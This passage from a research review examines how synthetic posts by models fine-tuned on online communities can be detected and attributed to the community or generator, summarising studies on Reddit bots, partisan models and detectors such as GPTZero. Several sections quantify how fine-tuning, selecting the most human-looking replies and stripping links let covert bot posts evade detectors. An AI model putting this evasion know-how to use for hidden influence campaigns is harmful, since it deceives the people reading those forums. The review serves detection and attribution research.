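| RoBERTa | 39.8 | 13.1 | 47.1 |
| Random guessing | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

In 78% of RoBERTa's errors, the chosen writer was from the other group. Random errors would give 55%, since six of the eleven wrong writers are in that group. The figure for the style features was 59%, so topic contributed very little to their errors.

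This ranking reverses the one for the Reddit bots, where RoBERTa did far better than Writeprints. Length is probably part of the reason, since the articles averaged about 1,050 words, which was enough text to measure the style features. The other likely reason is that topic and subreddit nearly always went together in the Reddit data, so relying on topic helped identify the subreddit. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the bots' comments would have strengthened any such reliance, because nothing in the training penalised it.

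The evidence suggests that the 43.6% accuracy depends mostly on topic and on jargon closely tied to it. It is unknown how much of that accuracy would remain if every bot wrote about the same topic.

### A test that would separate them

The bots' own forum has most of what such a test needs. In its mixed threads, the bot that opens the thread sets the subject, and the other bots reply in their own styles.

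A researcher could train the classifier only on threads by a single bot and test it only on mixed ones. According to *What is this?*, disumbrationist tagged every thread with its type. Diwan and colleagues published the comments' IDs, so the researcher should be able to match comments to threads. If the mixed threads, about a quarter of the total, also contain a quarter of the comments, each bot has about 900 comments in them, which is plenty for testing. The researcher would need to leave out the "hybrid" threads and anything posted after disumbrationist switched to a single shared model in January 2020.

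The errors would be as informative as those in the *Guardian* test. For example, the r/boardgames bot replied to a thread that the r/adviceanimals bot opened about warehouse workers' bonuses. The correct label for that reply is r/boardgames. If the classifier picks r/adviceanimals, the thread's subject probably caused the error, while any other wrong label is an ordinary mistake.

Suppose that, out of 100 such comments, the classifier gets 30 right, assigns 20 to the subreddit that opened the thread and assigns 50 to others. If the 70 wrong answers were spread evenly over the remaining 107 subreddits, we would expect fewer than one to go to the subreddit that opened the thread, so 20 would be clear evidence that the classifier relies on topic.

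The 30 right answers would need a closer look, because a bot can introduce its subreddit's topic into an unrelated discussion. The r/boardgames bot, for example, wrote about passing on "a good game" in a discussion of bonuses. To control for this, the researcher could use Tran and Ostendorf's method of replacing all but the most common words with their parts of speech, this time without adding any words from particular subreddits, and run the test again. Any remaining accuracy would be due to style in a fairly strict sense.

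A new experiment could control for subject from the start by fine-tuning one model per subreddit and having every model reply to the same few hundred posts. All replies to a given post would go in either the training set or the test set. Each model would then have written about every subject equally often, so the subject of a post would not help identify the source of a reply.

Modarres and colleagues organised their study of model families in this way, with 799 prompts. They also subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' responses to a prompt from the embedding of each response to it, which removes much of what the prompt determines. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8% because the subject matter had obscured differences between the models. The method requires every candidate's response to the same prompt, so an investigator couldn't use it on a stray comment, but it would suit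 an experiment on subreddit bots.

None of these tests would show whether the classifier recognises a community or only the bot that imitates it. It could help to train the classifier on the bots' comments and test it on the human-written comments that Diwan and colleagues collected from the same 108 subreddits, where a bot's accidental habits would not help it. If it still named the right subreddit well above chance, it would have learned something about the community. A low score would be harder to interpret, because human-written and synthetic comments also differ in general ways, such as readability.

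### Later work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the 108-way test with newer generators, or with the true source missing from the candidates. Diwan and colleagues left the latter, open-set case to future work. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) uses no candidate list, but its task is to name users and models, not communities.

Ghaffari and colleagues come closest to repeating this experiment. They collected about 16 million comments from 112 subreddits, and their software adapts recent language models to communities. Their F1 of 0.262 with ten communities is far below what Diwan and colleagues achieved with ten bots. The single shared model and the simple classifier could each explain the lower score, so it doesn't mean newer generators are harder to attribute. Running a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the output would help to separate the two explanations.

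The new work on closely related models concerns the generator more than the community. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on maths problems. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. They then added 5%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to the full correction, to produce a series of sister models, each slightly further from the original than the last.

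The more of the correction a model had, the easier it was to distinguish from the original. Neighbouring versions were much harder to tell apart. For Llama, the classifier's accuracy mostly stayed close to chance (50%), even though it had whole responses to work with. It would probably be at least as hard to tell apart two operators' nearly identical r/wallstreetbets bots using only one short comment.

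## Models built to speak for a community

Some social scientists fine-tune models on a community's posts to find out what its members think, whereas disumbrationist built the Reddit bots for entertainment. Surveys are slow and expensive, and people may not answer honestly about sensitive subjects. A model can answer any number of questions, although its answers may be wrong. The models described here answered questions in a laboratory, unlike the one that University of Zurich researchers later used to comment covertly on r/changemyview.

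This work matters for attribution because fine-tuning can transfer a community's opinions along with its vocabulary.

### Republican and Democratic models

In *COMMUNITYLM*, an early example, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two copies of the smallest GPT-2, one on tweets by Republicans and the other on tweets by Democrats, with about 4.76 million tweets each. They counted anyone who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones as a Democrat, and anyone who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones as a Republican. These rules select committed partisans, who are probably easier to tell apart than ordinary voters.

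The researchers gave both models the words "Dr. Fauci is a", referring to Anthony Fauci, a leading US government adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. These were the most probable next words:

| Republican model | Democratic model |
|---|---|
| liar (2.96%) | hero (10.36%) |
| joke (2.67%) | true (3.63%) |
| hero (2.13%) | national (2.08%) |
| doctor (1.62%) | physician (2.06%) |
| great (1.61%) | great (1.93%) |

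Suppose a post calls Fauci a hero, and the Democratic and Republican models were equally likely to have written it before we saw the wording. The Democratic model is 10.36 ÷ 2.13, or about 4.9, times as likely to produce "hero", so the probability that it wrote the post is 83%. "Liar" is weaker evidence, as far as the table shows. It isn't among the Democratic model's top five words, so that model's probability of producing it is at most 1.93%, and the odds in favour of the Republican model are at least 1.5 to 1. Both parties use the words "hero" and "liar", but the words are informative here because they express a stance on Fauci.

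To test the models, Jiang and colleagues used a survey from April 2020 in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30, each model completed a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier scored every completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the researchers averaged each model's scores. For each person or group, they predicted that the party whose model had the higher average also gave the higher rating in the survey.

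With fine-tuning, the predictions were right 97.33% of the time over five runs, or for about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%, because Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 items. Two simpler methods each got 28 right, about one fewer than with fine-tuning. One averaged the sentiment of real tweets that mentioned the person's surname or the group's name. The other used GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, without fine-tuning, and started its prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent.

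The 97% also does not measure attribution accuracy. Each prediction used 2,000 texts, and Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from individual synthetic tweets.

They also found that much of the output was copied. With the best-performing prompt, about 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's matched tweets in the training data. They recommend fewer passes through the data and more random word choice to reduce copying. An investigator who found copied output could identify the community by searching for the original tweets, without a classifier.

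*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) extended the approach to six communities, including r/wallstreetbets and r/NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions. Wald and Pfahler prompted the models with the names of demographic groups and measured how negative or toxic the replies were. They mostly compared replies about different groups from the same model, because a forum that is hostile about everything would otherwise look especially prejudiced.

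### Turning a forum into questions and answers

GPT-2 can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, such as a request to choose one of four answers. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) therefore converted posts from five political subreddits and three about diet into pairs of instructions and answers.

Their program sorted the posts by topic and drew 50 posts on one topic from each community. It gave them to GPT-4o with instructions to rely only on the posts, not on prior knowledge of the subreddits. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions likely to divide the communities and an answer for each community. It also wrote multiple-choice questions and marked the answer each community would choose. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each community's open-ended answers and tested it on the multiple-choice questions.

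One question was how the government should tax legal marijuana. The answer for r/Liberal was that "taxes should fund public services and health initiatives", while the one for r/Conservative advised against high taxes because they would strengthen black markets. The answers differ in stance and in framing (what they emphasise), but neither contains any slang. GPT-4o wrote both, so a model fine-tuned on such answers learns to express a forum's opinions in GPT-4o's prose. A classifier that relied on forum vocabulary would have little evidence to use.

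This table shows each method's average accuracy on test questions about topics absent from the fine-tuning data. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25%.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, politics | GPT-3.5, politics | Llama 3.1 8B, diet | GPT-3.5, diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 relevant posts in the prompt | 20.2 | 50.1 | 27.3 | 58.6 |
| Subreddit's name in the prompt | 54.9 | 64.2 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
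| Fine-tuning | 55.5 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning and name | 60.9 | 66.5 | 60.3 | 62.6 |

He and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning beat prompting with real posts. For Llama, prompting was a weak baseline because such long prompts often led it to produce text unrelated to the question. Prompting with only the subreddit's name did almost as well as fine-tuning, and slightly better for GPT-3.5 on politics. The models had evidently learned a good deal about these forums in their original training, so an operator who only wants to reproduce a well-known forum's opinions may not need to fine-tune a model.

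GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test, so if it misread a community, a model could score well by repeating the mistake. He et al. acknowledge that this may inflate the scores.

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits and 13 models. The best models chose the community's answer about 65% of the time. Putting examples in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning. For instance, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 60.7% with examples and 56.5% after fine-tuning.

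### How much a stance reveals

Chen and colleagues also ran, in effect, a small test of how well people can attribute text to a community. Four volunteers who knew Reddit decided which of two subreddits each of GPT-4o's answers represented, and they also answered some of the multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa between their combined judgements and GPT-4o's labels was 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two options were equally common, they agreed on about 91% of items. Some jargon may have remained in the answers, but the volunteers probably relied mostly on the opinions.

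The paper's abstract reports human accuracy as 81% and compares it with the models' 65%. The 81% appears to be the kappa, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Stance separates some communities better than others. The models did well on diet and religion and badly on music and technology. Chen and colleagues suggest that music forums differ in taste more than in ideology. Even political forums can share a position. In He and colleagues' data, the r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/Conservative answers on marijuana taxes both warned about black markets, so that argument alone would not distinguish them.

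Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tried to isolate a community's preferences by using its votes. They gave models a Reddit post, several real comments on it and each comment's estimated share of the upvotes, then asked them to pick the source community from a list. GPT-4o was correct 84.3% of the time. Without the vote shares, it kept 92% of that accuracy, or about 78%. Topic and wording were therefore enough for most of the answers, and the votes added less than seven points even though they are the most direct evidence of what a community approves of.

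An imitation may also get the community's stance wrong. *Handle with CARE* compared the reactions of two Gemini models to news about COVID-19 with real reactions on 207 subreddits. Adding the subreddit's name to the prompt brought the models' overall attitudes closer to each community's. But for individual articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in matching the community's attitude rose only from 59% to 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63% to 62%. A classifier that relied on stance could therefore attribute a single post to the wrong community even if it knew every community's views perfectly.

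Stance should survive rewording better than style does. If an operator had a chatbot rewrite the invented post "PUTS ON EVERYTHING!!! this market is a joke" as "I expect share prices to fall across the market," the forum's style would disappear but the pessimism would remain.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that language models reduced the differences in style between people's texts when polishing them. The meaning changed little, with 87% of the rewrites scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) points out that polishing removes shouting, profanity and repeated punctuation, all of which can mark a forum's style.

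Rewording can also change stance. The same paper cites 2026 work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which editing by a language model shifted the stance of essays in a shared direction. *Secret Keepers* (2024) tested classifiers that infer authors' traits from their writing. Their performance fell slightly more when a model was asked to rephrase the text than when it was asked to correct syntax and grammar, and the difference was larger for gender, age and political affiliation. The wording apparently carried some of the evidence of a person's politics. None of these studies tested a community classifier on reworded synthetic posts, so it is unclear how well attribution by stance would work on them.

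### Classifiers trained on real posts

Diwan and colleagues trained their classifier on the bots' comments. An investigator who has found one suspicious account usually has no labelled output from its generator, but can collect real posts from the communities the account might be imitating.

In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) built classifiers from real posts to study whether tools for detecting offensive language wrongly flag speech that is normal within a minority community. They grouped subreddits into Native American, Hispanic, Hawaiian, South Asian and African American communities, and trained a separate BERT classifier for each. Each classifier scored comments from 0 to 1 on how well they fitted its community, and the researchers counted 0.85 or more as a close match.

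Each community's classifier accepted between 52% and 64% of that community's own comments as close matches. Most classifiers' acceptance rates for other communities' comments were below 10%, but the South Asian classifier accepted 20.7% of the African American comments. If all five communities supplied equal numbers of comments, about 62% of those the South Asian classifier accepted would be South Asian, while 84% of those the Hispanic classifier accepted would be Hispanic.

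Separate classifiers suit an investigation because they can match a comment to several communities or to none. An investigator can add a candidate community without retraining the existing classifiers, and all of them might reject a text from an unlisted community. Khalid and colleagues didn't test whether they would. Each classifier's counterexamples came from the other four communities, so its training examples didn't cover the rest of Reddit. The researchers also chose not to separate style from topic, because whether a remark is offensive often depends on both.

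A classifier trained on real posts faces distribution shift when it is applied to synthetic ones. Training without the generator's output makes it harder to recognise that generator but helps in identifying the community, because the classifier hasn't learned to associate one bot's quirks with the forum it imitates.

An investigator could also fine-tune a model on each candidate community's text and train a classifier on the models' output. This would require no samples from the operator, and the classifier would at least have been trained on synthetic text. Using several base models would reduce the risk that the classifier learns patterns specific to one of them.

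### Using attribution to measure fidelity

If a classifier trained on real posts assigns synthetic ones to the intended community, the imitation must have captured something that distinguishes that community. Chu, He and colleagues (2024) used this test to measure fidelity in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. Their results also measure how well such a classifier handles synthetic text.

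The researchers studied six Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them. The communities had no forum or membership list, so the researchers identified them from clusters of people who retweeted one another. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on each community's tweets and had every model write about the same 27 topics, such as fasting. For comparison, they gave an unadapted model up to 250 of a community's tweets in the prompt and asked it to imitate them. They trained the classifier, another Llama 3 model, only on real tweets.

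| Tweets to classify | Score |
|---|---|
| Real tweets held back from training | 0.74 |
| Output of the fine-tuned models | 0.53 |
| Output of the prompted model | 0.40 |

The first score is accuracy and the other two are F1, so they are only roughly comparable. Chance is about 0.17. The classifier was not trained on any synthetic text, but it correctly classified the fine-tuned imitations about three times as often as chance.

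That result is better than it looks, because all six models wrote about the same topics. The classifier couldn't identify a community by topic alone, as the one for the 108 Reddit bots often could. The change of topics may also partly explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.53, since few of the real tweets contained the 27 keywords. However, the classifier and the generators were trained on the same collection of tweets. Chu and colleagues removed generated tweets that closely resembled real ones, but an investigator working with different posts from the same community might still get a lower score.

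Fine-tuning also mostly gave the better imitation by other measures. An expert on eating disorders compared 300 pairs of tweets and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as more typical of the community in 248. Measured by embedding distance, the fine-tuned output was closer to the real tweets than the prompted output was for five of the six communities. For the sixth, which discussed weight-loss drugs, it was about twice as far away as the prompted output.

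In *Bubble up*, Zarcone and Kopf (2023) had earlier scored imitations with generators instead of a classifier. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on each subreddit's real comments, measured how probable a text was under each model, and attributed the text to the subreddit whose model gave it the highest probability. They used this method to check programs that rewrote neutral sentences in the style of a subreddit. With one exception, the rewrites fitted the target subreddit best. However, the neutral sentences appear to have been toned-down comments from the target subreddit itself. If so, their topic would have pointed to that subreddit before any rewriting.

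A high attribution score doesn't guarantee a realistic imitation, since a caricature is easy to recognise. Ghaffari and colleagues compared five ways of dividing Reddit users into communities before fine-tuning. Dividing them by subreddit gave the highest F1 for recovering the community, 0.262, but that model's output scored only 0.079 on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a collection of synthetic text resembles real text. Grouping users by the similarity of their writing lowered the F1 to 0.132 but raised MAUVE to 0.205.

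Ghaffari and colleagues trained their classifier on synthetic text, so its score shows that the model wrote differently for each community, but not that these differences match those between the real communities. Testing for a match would require classifying the same output with a classifier trained on the real comments.

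## Generators fine-tuned in private

Chu and colleagues trained the models they studied, so they could collect as much output as they wanted. The operator of a covert campaign would normally keep a fine-tuned model private, leaving investigators without its weights or any labelled samples of its output. Dawkins and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, measured how much harder it is to detect synthetic text under these conditions. They did not test community attribution, which may still be easy when a text is hard to detect as synthetic.

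### Detection with and without samples from the generator

The researchers started from 11,000 organic tweets, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The tweets all dated from before March 2022, so language models are unlikely to have written many of them. They then had GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models write 505,159 tweets on the same topics. Most of these were organic tweets reworded by models that had not been fine-tuned. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, only about 56,000 came from fine-tuned models.

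For the main comparison, GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each organic tweet, and every model wrote a new tweet from the summary. Each synthetic tweet had an organic counterpart that made the same point, so a detector could not rely on topic. The models did this before and after fine-tuning on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

In the most favourable test, the researchers trained a RoBERTa detector on organic tweets and on output from the same generator it was tested on. They also tried four off-the-shelf detectors, including the commercial GPTZero. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The fine-tuned models are those trained on 2,000 tweets.

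| Generator | Trained detector, before fine-tuning | Trained detector, after fine-tuning | GPTZero, before fine-tuning | GPTZero, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 71.6 | 94.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7 | 74.1 | 97.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2 | 80.3 | 91.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 49.8 |

GPTZero did no better than guessing on text from the fine-tuned models, and no other off-the-shelf detector exceeded 61%. Putting an organic tweet in the prompt also made detection harder, but by less. When unadapted GPT-4o wrote variations on an organic tweet, the trained detector was still 86.7% accurate.

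An accuracy of 71.6% overstates how useful the trained detector is, because organic posts usually far outnumber synthetic ones. When set to flag only 1% of organic tweets, the detector caught just 12.9% of tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o. If 100 of 10,000 tweets were synthetic, it would flag about 13 of them along with 99 organic tweets, so nearly nine out of ten flagged tweets would be organic.

Dawkins and colleagues made detection harder by removing all links and mentions of other users, which the fine-tuned models imitated badly. With these left in, detection accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o was 79.2%. The researchers argue that a capable operator could add realistic links and mentions separately, so the lower figure, measured with them removed, assumes an operator who does so.

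People did worse than the trained detector. The researchers recruited 250 participants online and asked each to label 30 tweets, half of them synthetic. Two of the synthetic tweets were obvious giveaways; one began "As an AI assistant". The researchers discarded the answers of the 94 people who labelled at least one of these as human-written. The remaining 156 were right 61.2% of the time when the synthetic tweets came from unadapted GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. Many looked for formal language, correct grammar and too many emojis, which were useful cues for the unadapted model but misleading for the fine-tuned one.

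Readers can struggle to tell synthetic threads from real ones even when the model has not been fine-tuned. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed people a real Reddit thread next to a synthetic one of the same length and asked which was real. Participants chose correctly 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the synthetic thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Both models had only a simple prompt telling them to behave like Reddit users.

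### Training a detector on a sister model

Investigators who cannot get samples from an operator's model might build a similar model and train a detector on its output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this idea under favourable conditions, using pairs of models built on the same base model. The models in each pair differed only in whether they were fine-tuned on 800 or 2,000 tweets from the same collection.

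This table shows how well different detectors recognised tweets by one generator, Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on 800 tweets.

| Source of the detector's synthetic training tweets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The generator itself | 86.4 |
| Its sister, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 78.2 |
| Six fine-tuned models with other base models | 73.4 to 77.8 |
| Its own base model, unadapted | 56.1 |
| Three other unadapted models | 50.9 to 52.1 |

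On 1,000 tweets, half of them synthetic, the detector trained on the generator's output would make 136 errors, while the one trained on the sister model's output would make 218, or 60% more. Across all eight fine-tuned models, training on the sister model's output instead of the generator's lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 8.9 percentage points.

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that their methods cannot feasibly detect text from a private fine-tuned model. That is fair when accusing someone based on a single tweet. But the detector trained on the sister model kept 28 of the original detector's 36 points above chance, so a similar model is still quite useful for training a detector.

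The fine-tuning data also seems to have mattered more than the base model. A detector trained on text from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company, scored 77.8%, almost as high as the one trained on text from the sister model. A detector trained on text from the generator's own base model scored only 56.1%.

Training on the same tweets may have given different models similar writing patterns. If so, models fine-tuned on the same community's posts might also share patterns that a community classifier could use. Alternatively, the detectors trained on text from unadapted models may have relied on obvious signs, such as emojis, that disappear with fine-tuning. Detectors trained on text from fine-tuned models would have had to learn subtler differences from the organic tweets, which came from the same collection in every test. Fine-tuning the same base models on a second set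 of tweets would help distinguish these explanations.

A detector that uses word probabilities was even more sensitive to the choice of model. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable under a language model than plausible alternatives. The researchers scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random synthetic text as more suspicious than a random organic one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the generator in the table, AUC was 0.815 with the generator's own probabilities, 0.720 with the base model's and 0.690 with the sister's. More fine-tuning on the same collection had apparently changed the probabilities enough to make the sister a worse substitute than the base model. Detection would not have this problem if the generators produced identical output, but then nobody could tell which generator had written a text.

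In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) prompted two models to imitate more than 6,000 Reddit and Telegram users and trained detectors on the results. The best detectors had an AUC of about 0.97 on new users from the same data, but only about 0.72 on posts by real Twitter bots that had revealed themselves by accident. They still outperformed the off-the-shelf detectors tested on the Twitter posts, so the synthetic training data helped.

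### Imitating particular users

The results of Pagan and colleagues' "computational Turing test" seem at first to contradict the Canadian results. Their models wrote one-sentence replies imitating 250 users on X, 492 on r/politics and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. They then trained a BERT classifier to distinguish these replies from organic ones. Like the trained detector in the Canadian study, the classifier was trained on samples from the same generator that produced its test text.

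The classifier's accuracy never fell below 85% when the prompt described the user but included none of their writing. Adding ten of the user's replies and some related earlier posts, and in some cases fine-tuning the model, generally lowered accuracy to between 75% and 85% for the four models that were hardest to detect. Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that another classifier scored as most human typically lowered it by a further 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues report 70% to 80% as their overall result.

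| | Dawkins and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, including GPT-4o, all trained to follow instructions | Nine openly available models, four of them not trained to follow instructions |
| Platforms | X | X, Bluesky and Reddit |
| Task | A tweet with a given topic and stance | A reply to a given message, in the manner of a given user |
| Fine-tuning data | Tweets on random topics | Earlier replies from the same dataset |
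| Organic text for comparison | Tweets with the same topic and stance | Randomly chosen messages from the same dataset |
| Accuracy of the trained detector | 71.6% to 85.7% after fine-tuning | 75% to 85% for the four hardest models, before selecting replies |

The final accuracies overlap, so the studies mostly agree on how detectable a good imitation is. They still disagree about how much fine-tuning contributes.

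Much of this disagreement could come from the studies' different starting points. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models trained to be helpful assistants and compared them with the same models prompted with only a topic, so fine-tuning could remove an obvious chatbot style. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, after giving the models examples and context. It helped mainly with the instruction-trained models. When it made text easier to detect, the model was usually one without that training, which had less of a chatbot style to remove.

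The tasks differed too. Pagan and colleagues' models had to predict what a user would say, often without the rest of the conversation, so their classifier could use differences in content as well as style. Dawkins and colleagues matched the content closely. Their choice of X probably also made their models' posts harder to detect, since Pagan and colleagues found replies on X harder to detect than those on Reddit and Bluesky. The choice of model may matter as well, since fine-tuned GPT-4o was the hardest generator to detect in Dawkins and colleagues' study, and Pagan and colleagues did not test it.

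Making text harder to detect did not necessarily make it a better imitation of the user. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning between the synthetic reply and the user's real one fell from 0.25 with the basic prompt to 0.19 when the researchers kept the reply that looked most human. If an operator selects posts to evade a detector, those posts might therefore lose some of the opinions that identify a community.

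### When detection fails but community attribution succeeds

Detection compares synthetic text with organic text, while community attribution compares one community's language with another's. Text that perfectly imitated a community would be indistinguishable from that community's own writing but would still differ from other communities' writing.

Suppose 20% of comments on r/wallstreetbets contain the word "puts", compared with 1% on r/personalfinance. A perfect imitation of r/wallstreetbets would also use "puts" in 20% of comments and would match members' comments in every other respect, so no detector could do better than guess. But "puts" would still be 20 times as common as on r/personalfinance, so the word would help a community classifier just as much as it does with members' comments.

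The imitation would then be as easy to attribute to the community as a member's own writing, which may not be easy. Khalid and colleagues' classifiers, for example, missed more than a third of the comments from the communities they were meant to identify, and would miss perfect imitations just as often.

A version of the argument also holds for imperfect imitations. Suppose a community classifier assigns 60% of members' comments to r/wallstreetbets but only 40% of a model's imitations. Someone could turn it into a detector by calling a comment organic whenever the classifier answers "r/wallstreetbets". With equal numbers of organic and synthetic comments, this detector would be right 60% of the time. In general, if the two rates differ by d, the resulting detector has an accuracy of

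(1 + d) ÷ 2

If the best possible detector is 55% accurate, d is at most 0.10. The community classifier would then recognise the imitations at a rate within 10 percentage points of its rate for members' comments.

This guarantee depends on the best possible detector, not the one an investigator has. GPTZero's 49.4% on fine-tuned GPT-4o does not provide it, because another detector reached 71.6% on the same kind of text. At 71.6%, the formula allows a difference of at least 43 points, enough to ruin community attribution. General detectors may even be misleading. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that features that normally separate organic from synthetic text often point the wrong way when a model imitates someone's personal style.

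The organic text must also come from the community in question. If a model imitates Twitter in general, as the Canadian models did, detection and community attribution could both fail.

The closest evidence that detectors can miss synthetic text that still matches a specific style comes from literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the works of 30 authors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts and 97% of those from models that were only prompted. When readers compared the fine-tuned models' excerpts with trained writers' imitations of the same authors, readers from creative-writing programmes judged the model's version closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and other readers about 80%. Both groups knew which author each excerpt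 was meant to imitate, which made the task easier than choosing an author from a list.

Prompting alone can produce the opposite result, where detection works well but attribution mostly fails. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five texts by a Reddit user and a summary of what to write. They trained classifiers to recognise 100 users from their real writing. The classifiers placed the right user in their top five guesses for 89.7% of real texts but only 27.1% of GPT-4o's imitations, where chance is 5%. The figure was still 18.8% when GPT-4o was given the summary without the example texts, probably because the summary revealed the user's usual topics. GPTZero labelled fewer than 1% of the imitations as human.

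One of the researchers' follow-up tests shows that imitations can also become harder to detect without becoming more like the person they imitate. The researchers chose example texts of about the same length as the one to be written, and averaged the results over three models. The share of Reddit imitations that GPTZero labelled as human rose from 10.9% to 51.5%, while the right user stayed among the top five guesses about 35% of the time and a separate measure of style got worse.

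Newer models are still far from perfect at imitation when they rely on prompts. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Most models' output remained clearly separate from the reviewers' own writing. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the writing samples far more than human authors reused their own.

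Ghaffari and colleagues found a trade-off between recognisable communities and realistic text across all five of their ways of grouping users. This may not count against the argument, as it appears to, because the five versions imitated different sets of communities, and some sets may be harder to tell apart even in organic text. The result also depends on how realism is measured. The version based on subreddits did worst on MAUVE, but it was the best at predicting real replies and came closest to their mix of positive and negative sentiment. A fair comparison would need the same classifier's score on organic comments for each grouping.

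If the argument is right, an investigator should not discard posts just because a detector classifies them as organic. Diwan and colleagues' three-step scheme starts with detection. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the trained detector in the Canadian study would miss 87 of every 100 tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o, so they would be discarded before anyone tried to attribute them. Running the community classifier on every post would avoid this loss, but it would mix the imitations with members' own posts, and separating them might require evidence from many posts together.

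None of these studies measured both detection and community attribution on text from models fine-tuned on individual communities. A direct test would fine-tune one model per subreddit and train a detector for each on the subreddit's organic comments and the model's imitations. A community classifier trained only on organic comments would then label new organic comments and the imitations. The most informative imitations would be those the detector recognises 70% to 80% of the time, as in both the Canadian study and Pagan and colleagues' work. Under the formula, community attribution at that level could work almost as well as on organic comments or fail badly.

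## Generators that write alike

If two generators produce every text with the same probability, no classifier can tell their texts apart. The total variation distance measures how far two generators are from this case, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any property a text can have, such as containing the word "puts", the share of texts with that property may differ between the two generators. The distance is the largest such difference over all possible properties, however complicated.

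Suppose two generators can write only three comments, with these probabilities:

| Comment | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy the dip" | 50% | 30% |
| "Hold" | 30% | 30% |
| "Sell everything" | 20% | 40% |

"Buy the dip" separates the generators by 20 percentage points and no other property does better, so the distance is 0.2. Now suppose each generator writes 100 comments. The best strategy is to name whichever generator is more likely to write the comment in question. That gives 50 right answers for "Buy the dip", 40 for "Sell everything" and 30 for "Hold", where either guess is as good. The total is 120 out of 200, or 60%. For any two equally likely generators,

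best accuracy = ½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

This is the earlier formula (1 + d) ÷ 2, except that d is now the largest difference any classifier could find. It follows from Le Cam's lemma, which *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies to synthetic images. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the same d to argue that detection has limits. If d is less than 0.2 for synthetic and organic text, even the best detector has an AUC below 0.7.

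The limit applies to a single text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the distance between batches of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, so a small difference becomes detectable with enough posts. But if the distance is 0 for a single text, it stays 0 for any number of posts.

With more than two generators, the best strategy is still to name the one most likely to have written the text. If K generators are identical and equally likely, they all give the text the same probability, so any choice is right one time in K. With ten such generators, no method can average better than 10% accuracy.

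### Naming the forum without naming the generator

Suppose three identical generators imitate r/wallstreetbets, three others, also identical to one another, imitate r/askscience, and the two groups never write the same comment. A classifier could then identify the forum every time but the generator only a third of the time, because nothing in a comment distinguishes the three generators that might have written it.

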